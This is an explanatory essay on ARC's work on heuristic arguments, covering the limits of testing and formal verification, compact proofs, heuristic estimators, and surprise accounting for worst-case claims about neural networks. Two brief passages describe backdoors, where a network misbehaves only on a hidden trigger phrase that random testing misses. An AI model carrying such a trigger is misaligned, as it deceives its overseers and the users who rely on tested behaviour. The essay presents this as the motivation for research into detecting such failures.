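# Heuristic arguments and surprise accounting for worst-case claims about neural networks

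## Why can neither testing nor proof settle what a network does on rare inputs?

A heuristic argument is mathematical reasoning that gives a best estimate of a quantity without proving it. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, nobody has proved that one tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, which stands until someone points out a pattern that changes it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark) is a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal method for neural networks. It hopes to predict a network's behavior from its internal structure, including in situations too rare to turn up in any test. ARC proposes scoring such arguments by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how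 much an argument assumes and how much coincidence it leaves unexplained.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text in numerical form, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by some of the weights and then applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero (ReLU). A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples are good. Developers can therefore read every number in a network and run it as often as they like without knowing why it produces its outputs or what it would do on an input unlike any they have tried.

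The two established ways to gain confidence in a network are to test it on examples and to prove a theorem about it. Both have trouble with rare inputs, for different reasons.

### What tests leave open

The usual test is sampling, which means drawing inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the results. The random draws require an input distribution, which fixes how probable each input is.

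Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of inputs from that distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After ten thousand such trials, the rate could still be three in ten thousand, which would mean 300,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day. Lowering the bound a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many trials.

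This limit shows up with language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a single fixed prompt. (A language model draws each word at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many replies.) The paper uses exact 99% confidence intervals, for which n trials without a harmful reply give an upper bound of roughly 5.3/n. When the word choice was made less random, no harmful reply appeared and the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. When it was made more random, four harmful replies appeared and the interval jumped.

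Their remedy is to search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The sum is a true lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a danger exists, but not that the danger is small, because harmful replies in the unsearched part of the tree are not counted. Nobody can search the whole tree, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and replies of only 20 fragments, it has about 10⁹⁴ branches.

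All of these bounds also depend on the distribution the testers drew inputs from. The 3/n figure no longer applies if that distribution changes or if someone chooses inputs deliberately. For example, a network might misbehave only when its input contains one particular long phrase. Random tests will almost never include the phrase, so the measured failure rate will be zero, but a person who knows the phrase can make the network fail every time.

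A claim about an average has the form "over this distribution, the expected score is at least b". A worst-case claim has the form "for every input in this class, the output has this property", and it covers inputs that almost never occur. Anyone who relies on a commitment (a system's fixed choice for a stated situation) before that situation arises will want the worst-case claim. The situation may be rare, or an opponent may bring it about deliberately, and a good average over ordinary inputs gives little assurance in either case.

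### What formal verification can cover

Formal verification addresses worst-case claims directly. It proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region, whereas a test checks one input (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

The dominant technique is bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input number, pushes the ranges through the first layer to get ranges for that layer's outputs, and continues to the last layer. Each range is certain to contain the true value. If the final ranges lie inside the safe region, the property holds for every input in the starting region, including those nobody has run. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the network may be unsafe or the method may be too crude to give narrow ranges.

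A small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows why tracking only ranges gives loose bounds. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4, twice the true width. The sum could reach 4 only if y₁ and y₂ both equaled 2, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. The ranges don't record that y₁ and y₂ both depend on x₂, and the resulting slack can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

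Better methods keep track of linear formulas in the original inputs, and in this example they recover the exact answer. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can repeatedly split the input region and treat each piece separately. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Memory also limits verification, because standard programs keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor.

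*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in that year's round of the annual competition. The smallest network had about a hundred parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and the largest had 138 million. For small networks, verification can establish worst-case claims. One benchmark consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. In another, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, the tools must determine whether a safety certificate for a controller holds in every state within a bounded space, which is close to what a relying party would want.

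The questions about the larger networks are much narrower. For the network with 138 million parameters, an image classifier, they concern slight changes to the pixels of particular photographs. They test local robustness, which requires every input within a tiny distance of a given example to receive the same label. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the most widely studied kind of property. It can be hard to establish even when the developers have trained the network with verification in mind. On six such image classifiers, the strongest tool in the competition ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Its highest timeout rate on any of the six was 14%.

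Existing verification methods mostly cannot handle language models. These models belong to a family of networks called transformers, and the largest have trillions of parameters. The transformers in the competition's image benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000, because the proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The competition's text benchmark uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that works on sentence encodings from a language model. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing verification techniques do not readily apply to large language models, given the size of their inputs and outputs, their random word-by-word generation and the small probabilities involved. As recently as October, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) described principled methods for verifying such models as an urgent need.

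### Can understanding shorten the proof?

Most verifiers look only at a network's architecture and weights, with no idea of what the network has learned to do. Perhaps a proof could be much shorter if its author understood the learned method. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with ARC's funding. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.)

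They trained very small transformers from 151 random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could check every one and knew the true accuracy.

The transformer learned a simple method. Its attention mechanism assigns a share of weight to each position in the input, and that share grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number there goes up by one. The largest number therefore receives most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output. The other parts of the network, such as those that depend on the order of the numbers, have almost no effect.

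Each proof in the study has two components. The first is a theorem that a certain computation, run on the weights of any network of this type, returns a figure no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that computation on the network at hand. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. They devised 102 strategies. A few of them show the pattern:

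| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic: check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic: check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for shared variables | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with simple approximations of two matrices | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
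| The same, with cruder bounds on the approximation errors | 2²² | 0.000003 |

The cubic proof uses a property of the attention mechanism. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, then it is also right on every sequence that mixes them. This reduces the computation about four-million-fold, but the proof has to assume the least favourable ordering of the numbers, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by between four and five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They assume the worst case for the third number and bound several parts of the network separately. This reduces the computation by another factor of sixteen but leaves nearly 30% of inputs without a guarantee, even though the networks fail on less than 0.1%.

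These bounds apply to average accuracy, so they are even less satisfying as support for a worst-case claim. A network with an accuracy bound of 0.9531 could still fail on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the bound does not identify which ones. Only the brute-force proof settles every case, and it amounts to testing every input.

### Why the bounds loosen

The loss has the same source as the extra width in the x₁ and x₂ example. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact. If the interaction between two parts is unknown, the proof must assume the most damaging combination, even if it can never happen. In a simple case, two quantities depend on the same variable, and bounding them separately lets that variable take two different values at once. The study removes much of this error by moving the shared part to one side before bounding. This step alone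 accounts for the difference between 0.349 and 0.702 in the table.

Worst-case bounds on small errors also compound. The attention mechanism depends on a product of four matrices, and after the researchers subtracted the part they understood, a small remainder was left. According to the slides of an October 2024 talk, *Compact Proofs* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), one measure of this remainder is about 1.8 when the matrices are multiplied out. A bound that takes the matrices one at a time and assumes the worst at each step gives about 97. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't pile up, much as the rounding errors in a long column of figures tend to cancel.

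ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws the stronger conclusion that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its example is an image-recognition network in which a neuron in an early layer responds to curves, and suitable weights connect it to a later neuron that also responds to curves. Researchers accept this as an explanation of the later neuron. But to prove anything about that neuron, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal, and deal in the same way with every other connection, however incidental.

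In general, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π look random, but no one has been able to prove that each digit occurs a tenth of the time. Engineers design cryptographic hash functions to scramble their inputs into outputs that look random, and a proof that they succeed also seems out of reach. Many facts about a large network are probably of this kind, true because nothing in particular makes them false.

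The experiment is limited evidence because it concerns a one-layer network on a toy task, and some of the looseness in the bounds comes from gaps in the researchers' understanding. Where their simplified picture of the attention mechanism was more accurate, the bounds tended to be tighter at the same proof length. Two follow-ups point in the same direction. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned rival explanations of small algebra-solving networks into proofs, and the better explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained a part of such networks that earlier studies had left unexplained, and gave a formal proof. Better understanding therefore helps, but it is unclear whether it helps enough in a deep network.

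*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt at proof so far, and its results are discouraging. Researchers had written earlier proofs by hand for each network and task, and this paper shows how one could in principle generate them automatically. The method starts with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few features. The proof then moves through the layers. At each one, it multiplies the error bound from the previous layer by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any difference, then adds a new error. If ten layers in a row can each stretch a difference threefold, the bound on an early error grows by a factor of 59,049, even if the error shrinks in practice. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer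 of one type, but vacuous bounds for the model as a whole.

AI removes some of the labour of verification. For example, AI wrote the code for Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. Gross and colleagues list automatic proof-writing among the open problems for scaling up their approach. But an automatic prover can find a short proof only if one exists, and the worry is that there often isn't one when a network's errors are structureless.

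### An estimate in place of a bound

Gross and colleagues suggest avoiding the difficulty by giving up worst-case treatment of the errors and settling for a heuristic guarantee about the typical case. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a network of the same design that takes ten input numbers, all different, instead of four. Brute force is hopeless at that size because there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu aimed to estimate the network's "soft accuracy", the probability it places on the correct answer, averaged over random inputs.

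For each possible value of the largest number, Wu tracks the distribution of the network's internal quantities from step to step. He represents each distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth, and so on. He computes some relationships exactly from the weights and elsewhere treats quantities as independent. For instance, the attention that goes to the largest number depends on its own score and the scores of the nine others, which Wu combines as if they were unrelated. The calculation takes about three seconds and broadly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

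For a thoroughly trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. Wu then added random noise to all the weights to produce 100 damaged networks with a wide range of accuracies. For these networks, the estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

The settings differ, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table, but the contrast is large. The cubic proof's bound was more than four points too low on an almost perfect network, while the estimate was off by two thousandths of a point. However, the estimate's error has no known direction. A proved bound can only be too pessimistic, whereas Wu's estimates for the damaged networks overestimated their accuracy. The test was also relatively easy because sampling measures average accuracy well, and Wu used 10,000 random inputs per damaged network to find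 the true values. An estimator of this kind would be most useful for failures that random inputs never reveal, which this experiment did not test. Wu also suspected that his argument made too many assumptions to pass the test of surprise accounting, though he had not done the full count.

### ARC's proposal

ARC wants to generalise what Wu did by hand. The method assumes by default that the parts of a network are unrelated except in ways that somebody has pointed out, and makes the best estimate on that basis. The estimate changes when someone points out new structure. Confidence in it comes from a thorough search for structure, whereas a proof would have to account for every structure that might exist. People could not carry out this search for a large network, so ARC proposes to automate it. It would set up an explanation with many free parameters, adjust them alongside the network's own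 training to minimise the total surprise, and then use the finished explanation to estimate how the network will behave. The explanation need not be readable to humans. The method does not provide certainty, but ARC believes it can scale.

In November 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which posed the problem of formalizing heuristic arguments. Blog posts late that year proposed using such arguments to detect when a network reaches a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. Surprise accounting and Wu's draft followed in June 2024. An ARC overview lists the other work up to that year: theoretical results on backdoors (hidden behaviour that a special trigger sets off), a consistency rule for estimators, and a study of rare outputs in small language models. In that study, a method inspired by heuristic arguments did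 better than plain sampling but no better than searching for inputs that cause those outputs. In 2025 ARC shifted its focus to what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimate from a network's structure can, with a suitable explanation, be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. In 2026 ARC developed estimation methods for random products and launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for networks with random weights. Christiano returned as executive director in the second half of that year.

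## What is a heuristic argument, and can it be made formal?

When Wu estimated a network's accuracy, he multiplied quantities as if they were unrelated, because he had no information about how they were connected. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this step the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events, P(A) and P(B), and know nothing about how A and B are connected, our best guess for the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B), until someone points out a connection. Likewise, without further information, our best guess for the average of X times Y is the average of X times the average of Y.

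The argument for the rule is only that someone who has to name a single number has no reason to guess that the events tend to occur together rather than apart. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the rule in almost the same form in a 2012 blog post. ARC asks whether an algorithm could apply the rule, and revise its estimates as new arguments arrive, without human judgement at each step.

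### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. How many pairs are there below one billion?

By the prime number theorem, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000,000, ln N is about 20.7, so roughly one number in 21 is prime. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, but under the presumption of independence it is 1/20.7², or about one in 429. This gives about 2.3 million pairs below N. Smaller numbers are prime more often, so adding up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range gives a more accurate estimate of 2.59 million.

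Small divisors show that the two events are connected. In the naive product, x and x + 2 each have an independent one-half chance of being odd, so both are odd a quarter of the time. In fact x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. The naive chance that 3 divides neither number is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual chance is 1/3, because x must avoid two of the three possible remainders, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and for any odd prime p it is 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

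Together, these factors multiply the estimate by about 1.32, raising it to 3,425,000. The actual number of pairs is 3,424,506. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N, but a heuristic argument cannot rule one out.

Such an estimate is still uncertain in two ways. The first is chance. The corrected estimate for the range from 10,000 to 10,100 is 1.6 pairs and there are four, which is unusual but no sign of a mistake. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. For example, the naive calculation for x and x + 1 also gives millions of prime pairs below a billion, and it implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The "probability 1" accounted only for chance and not for the possibility of an overlooked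 connection between x and x + 1.

A heuristic estimate can fall or rise as arguments are added. One example is Fermat's last theorem, which is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that a solution exists by treating "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as independent. For n = 4, this gives 2.8%. Checking a small case lowers the estimate to 2.3%, and further arguments change it to 1.4%, then 1.7%, then 2.2%.

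The method fails badly for n = 3. It implies that solutions almost certainly exist but are rare, with about one expected for numbers up to a hundred, two up to ten thousand and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen about 5% of the time if the estimate were sound. The method fails because an algebraic identity turns any solution into infinitely many others. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

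Such reversals seem to be unusual. The same method predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many, but very sparse, solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not check their own bias or measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

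### From arguments to an algorithm

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. The checker doesn't need to be clever, because someone else finds the proof. ARC wants an equivalent for heuristic arguments, which it calls a heuristic estimator and writes as

G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

Y is a formal expression for a number, such as the number of twin primes below a billion or a network's failure rate. Each π is an argument in some formal language. G returns its best estimate of Y given those arguments.

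Like a proof checker, G processes the arguments it receives and does not search for its own. But a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a valid proof, whereas G always returns a number, even with no arguments. G also has to accept several arguments at once, because a heuristic argument does not settle a question as a proof does, and an argument for a high value has to be combined with any argument for a low one.

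Existing theories do part of this job. The Cramér model, from 1936, replaces the primes with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. It applies to a narrow range of questions and misses the 32% correction for twin primes, and mathematicians judge informally when to trust it. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. The argument above would not by itself raise the probability that logical induction assigns to the twin prime conjecture. Such arguments could affect its probabilities only after a record of good predictions.

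Monte Carlo sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². Reasoning from a circuit's structure might distinguish them quickly. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when k internal bits are all 1, and each bit is 1 half of the time. With no known connection between the bits, the estimate is 2⁻ᵏ. Adding a second argument that two of the bits are almost always equal roughly doubles the estimate.

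The two methods also draw different conclusions from the same calculations. Suppose a sum has a million terms, the default guess for each is zero, and a thousand randomly chosen terms all turn out to be 7. Sampling assumes that the other terms are similar and gives an estimate of 7 million. What ARC calls a deductive estimator, the kind it wants, revises the guesses only for the thousand computed terms and gives 7,000. Sampling is clearly the better guide here, and Christiano and colleagues agree that good reasoning uses both. They want to isolate the deductive part because it can reach 7 million only through an argument that explains why the terms are all 7, whereas sampling gives that answer without an explanation.

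They could not define this distinction formally. Their definition of a heuristic estimator includes Monte Carlo methods. Banning randomness would not exclude them, because a program could test a fixed list of random-looking inputs and reach its estimate in the same way. ARC now describes the estimates it wants as "mechanistic", which also has no formal definition yet.

### Conditions for a coherent estimator

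Christiano and colleagues narrow the search by listing six conditions that a reasonable G should meet. The last column gives an example of what can go wrong without each condition.

| Condition | Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a plain number is that number | An estimator that returns 0 for everything passes the other five conditions |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y | Estimates of the parts don't add up to the estimate of the whole |
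| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives | The average of a square comes out negative |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves its estimate unchanged | Padding changes the answer |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference | An argument counts double if someone submits it twice |
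| Presumption of independence | The estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates, unless an argument connects X and Y | G has no default for products, so it can't reproduce even the naive twin prime estimate |

Christiano and colleagues give an example of an estimator that looks sensible but violates linearity. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one product equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the true total is 1. The presumption of independence would give 1/4 for each product and the right total.

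Two of the six conditions, those on irrelevant arguments and independence, are informal because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2022 the team knew of no estimator that satisfied all six, and did not think satisfying them would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

### A small circuit

The difficulty appears even in very simple calculations. Suppose a circuit receives two independent random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplies z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂. The task is to find its average output.

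The simplest method is mean propagation, which carries one number, the estimated mean, through each step:

1. The inputs z₁ and z₂ have mean 0.
2. The sum z₁ + z₂ has mean 0 + 0 = 0, and 1 + z₂ has mean 1 + 0 = 1.
3. If the two are independent, their product has mean 0 × 1 = 0.

The first two steps are exact. The third is wrong because both factors contain z₂ and tend to rise and fall with it.

Covariance measures this tendency. It is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so adding it corrects step 3 exactly. The covariance of z₂ with itself is its variance, 1. Adding the constant 1 to one factor and the independent input z₁ to the other doesn't change the covariance, so the covariance of the two factors is also 1, and the corrected mean is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, since z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂² has a mean of 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

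The method becomes approximate in longer circuits. The covariance between a product of two quantities and a third depends on how all three vary together, which pairwise covariances don't determine. Covariance propagation therefore assumes that the three follow a joint normal distribution. Tracking every pair takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the circuit's size, so a faster version tracks only some pairs and sets the other covariances to zero. An argument π is then a list of pairs to track, and two arguments combine into one longer list. Cumulant propagation extends the method to relationships among three or more quantities.

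This method meets all of the conditions except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. Nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z, so the method sets it to 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because the average of a square can't be negative. Zero was a poor guess because two quantities that are both strongly correlated with Y are usually correlated with each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives an average of 0.42, which is possible.

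There are efficient ways to make such repairs for covariances if one tracks every pair. Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for the higher-order relationships that avoids an exponential slowdown. Rounding negative answers up to zero would throw away the information behind them and could break linearity.

### Unpredictable errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further condition that would help narrow down the choice of G. They start from the principle that a rational person who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should raise it today. By analogy, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

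The running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Given no arguments, the estimator G treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it estimates 4.5 for each digit and 20 × 4.5 = 90 for Y. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate of Y to 90.5. Another showing that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, G returns the exact answer, 78.

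The first formal version of the principle is iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set drawn from it. The condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, let Π′ contain only the calculation for √101, and let Π contain the calculations for both √101 and √102. G's estimate given Π′ is 90.5, so, given Π′, G must also estimate that its estimate given Π will be 90.5. G should not predict a rise or a fall before the second digit is known.

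The second version, error orthogonality, also considers G's estimates of other quantities. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ drawn from Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in G's estimate of Y given all the arguments in Π. The second is G's estimate of X given some of those arguments. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the second to the estimate of Y would improve it, so G would not have used all the information in Π.

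Both conditions are hard to use because they require G to estimate its own output. G could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning its current estimate of Y, without being any better at estimating. The conditions also barely constrain how G should treat simple expressions, because even the simplest instances of the conditions contain G's own code.

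The paper therefore tries an objective substitute called accuracy, which replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over many similar problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero, so adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce its average squared error. Ordinary linear regression has this property, but it did badly on two test problems when used to merge several arguments into one estimate.

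One problem was to estimate the average product of several random variables that follow a joint bell curve with mean zero. The exact answer comes from splitting the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiplying the covariances of the pairs in each split, and adding up the results. There are 3 ways to pair four variables and 654,729,075 ways to pair twenty. An argument can add up a structured portion of these terms, and two arguments may cover overlapping portions. To merge them by regression, G needs the number of terms they share. The paper proves that computing this number is #P-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. It also conjectures that no other efficient merge would be exactly accurate. An approximate merge is possible but can be extremely slow when two arguments overlap almost completely.

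The other problem was estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of the products from every possible way of picking one entry from each row and column. Row totals, column totals and the grand total each give a rough estimate. Combining the three by regression is accurate on average, but it gives a negative number for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight zeros, and a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids this and has a natural justification, but it fails the accuracy test.

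Accuracy also depends on which collection of problems one averages over, and there is no obvious right choice. The authors reject it as a definition for these reasons, but have no satisfactory replacement. They still expect some version of the principle to hold, because the older conditions are too weak on their own. Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis describes an estimator for logic circuits that is linear and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

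### When someone chooses the arguments

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can lead away from the truth. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with a default estimate of 0 for their sum. If a heuristic argument incorporates a proof that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2.

This happens occasionally when arguments are chosen at random, but someone who selects the arguments can make it happen reliably. Take a sum of a million terms, each +1 or −1 without any pattern. The true total will usually be within about two thousand of zero. If the person selecting the arguments computes only the positive terms, G receives about 500,000 correct calculations and estimates the total at about 500,000.

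Some obvious remedies don't work in general. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues considered a debate in which one side argues for a high value and the other for a low one. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so that they balance on average. If the sides take turns revealing one term each, every exchange adds 1 to the estimate. In an infinite series of this kind, with terms that gradually shrink, the true total is finite but the estimate grows without limit. Proven bounds don't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues also constructed a quantity that certainly lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate can be moved back and forth between those bounds forever by well-chosen arguments.

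The paper's main reply is that G's output is a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments for effect. A recipient who suspects selection also has to consider where the arguments came from. For example, if a sender was looking for the strongest case for a high number, their failure to find a stronger one is itself evidence. G can't take this into account because it receives the arguments without their history. This seems right, but it leaves the hardest part, accounting for selection, to the recipient. Someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's commitment may well receive the argument from that developer.

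They also suggest that only badly behaved quantities have this problem. Once G has the corrected argument for twin primes, any valid argument that moved the estimate much further would be a major surprise in number theory. Part of their test for a good estimator is that, given a sound argument, its estimate should stay close to the accepted value whatever other arguments an adversary adds. But they have no definition of a well-behaved quantity. They write that if ordinary quantities had the same problem, this goal would be impossible and the whole project would be in question. It isn't obvious whether a neural network's failure rate is well behaved.

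The 2024 paper suggests surprise accounting as a partial remedy. This method counts every calculation in an argument against it, so the list of 500,000 positive terms would score badly. Such a list could still skew G's estimate, but surprise accounting would help a search favor short arguments that explain something.

### What is still undefined

The 2022 paper ended with three open problems: finding any estimator that meets the six conditions, formalizing as many convincing heuristic arguments as possible without also accepting spurious ones, and finding better estimators for logic circuits. In a 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues still described finding a G that merges arguments reasonably as an important and difficult open problem. Most of the work behind the 2024 paper was done in 2023, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on it.

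The first two problems still appear to be open in 2026. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports no estimator that meets the 2022 conditions. ARC has no good way to encode structure as an argument, and no complete account of how an estimate should change once someone points structure out. The researcher adds that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. The current best guess is that arguments should be certain kinds of compressed description.

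The matching sampling principle, ARC's newer focus, is a more practical test because researchers can compare an estimate with sampling without first agreeing on what a valid argument is. This has made progress easier to see on particular kinds of network, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of a valid argument. Without an agreed G, two parties could accept every step of a heuristic argument and still disagree about the number it supports, whereas running the same proof checker on the same proof would give them the same verdict.

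## How does surprise accounting measure an explanation?

Researchers can compare two explanations of the same behavior even without an agreed estimator. ARC's scoring method, surprise accounting, uses the standard measure of surprise from information theory. An event of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads has one bit, and ten heads in a row have ten bits because their probability is 1 in 2¹⁰.

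The method asks how surprising a behavior still is for someone who has the explanation, and it also charges for anything surprising in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation depends on something that happens to be true for no apparent reason. For example, checking that a weight is positive adds one bit if the weight was equally likely to be negative. A check adds nothing if its result follows from earlier parts of the explanation. The second term measures how unlikely the behavior would seem to someone who knew only the explanation. A better explanation has a lower total.

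ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds, but they measured length in operations and tightness in accuracy, which have no common unit, so they had no single score for the trade-off. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits, so a longer explanation is worth having if it removes more bits from the remaining surprise than its extra length adds.

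### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates in three layers, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

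| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

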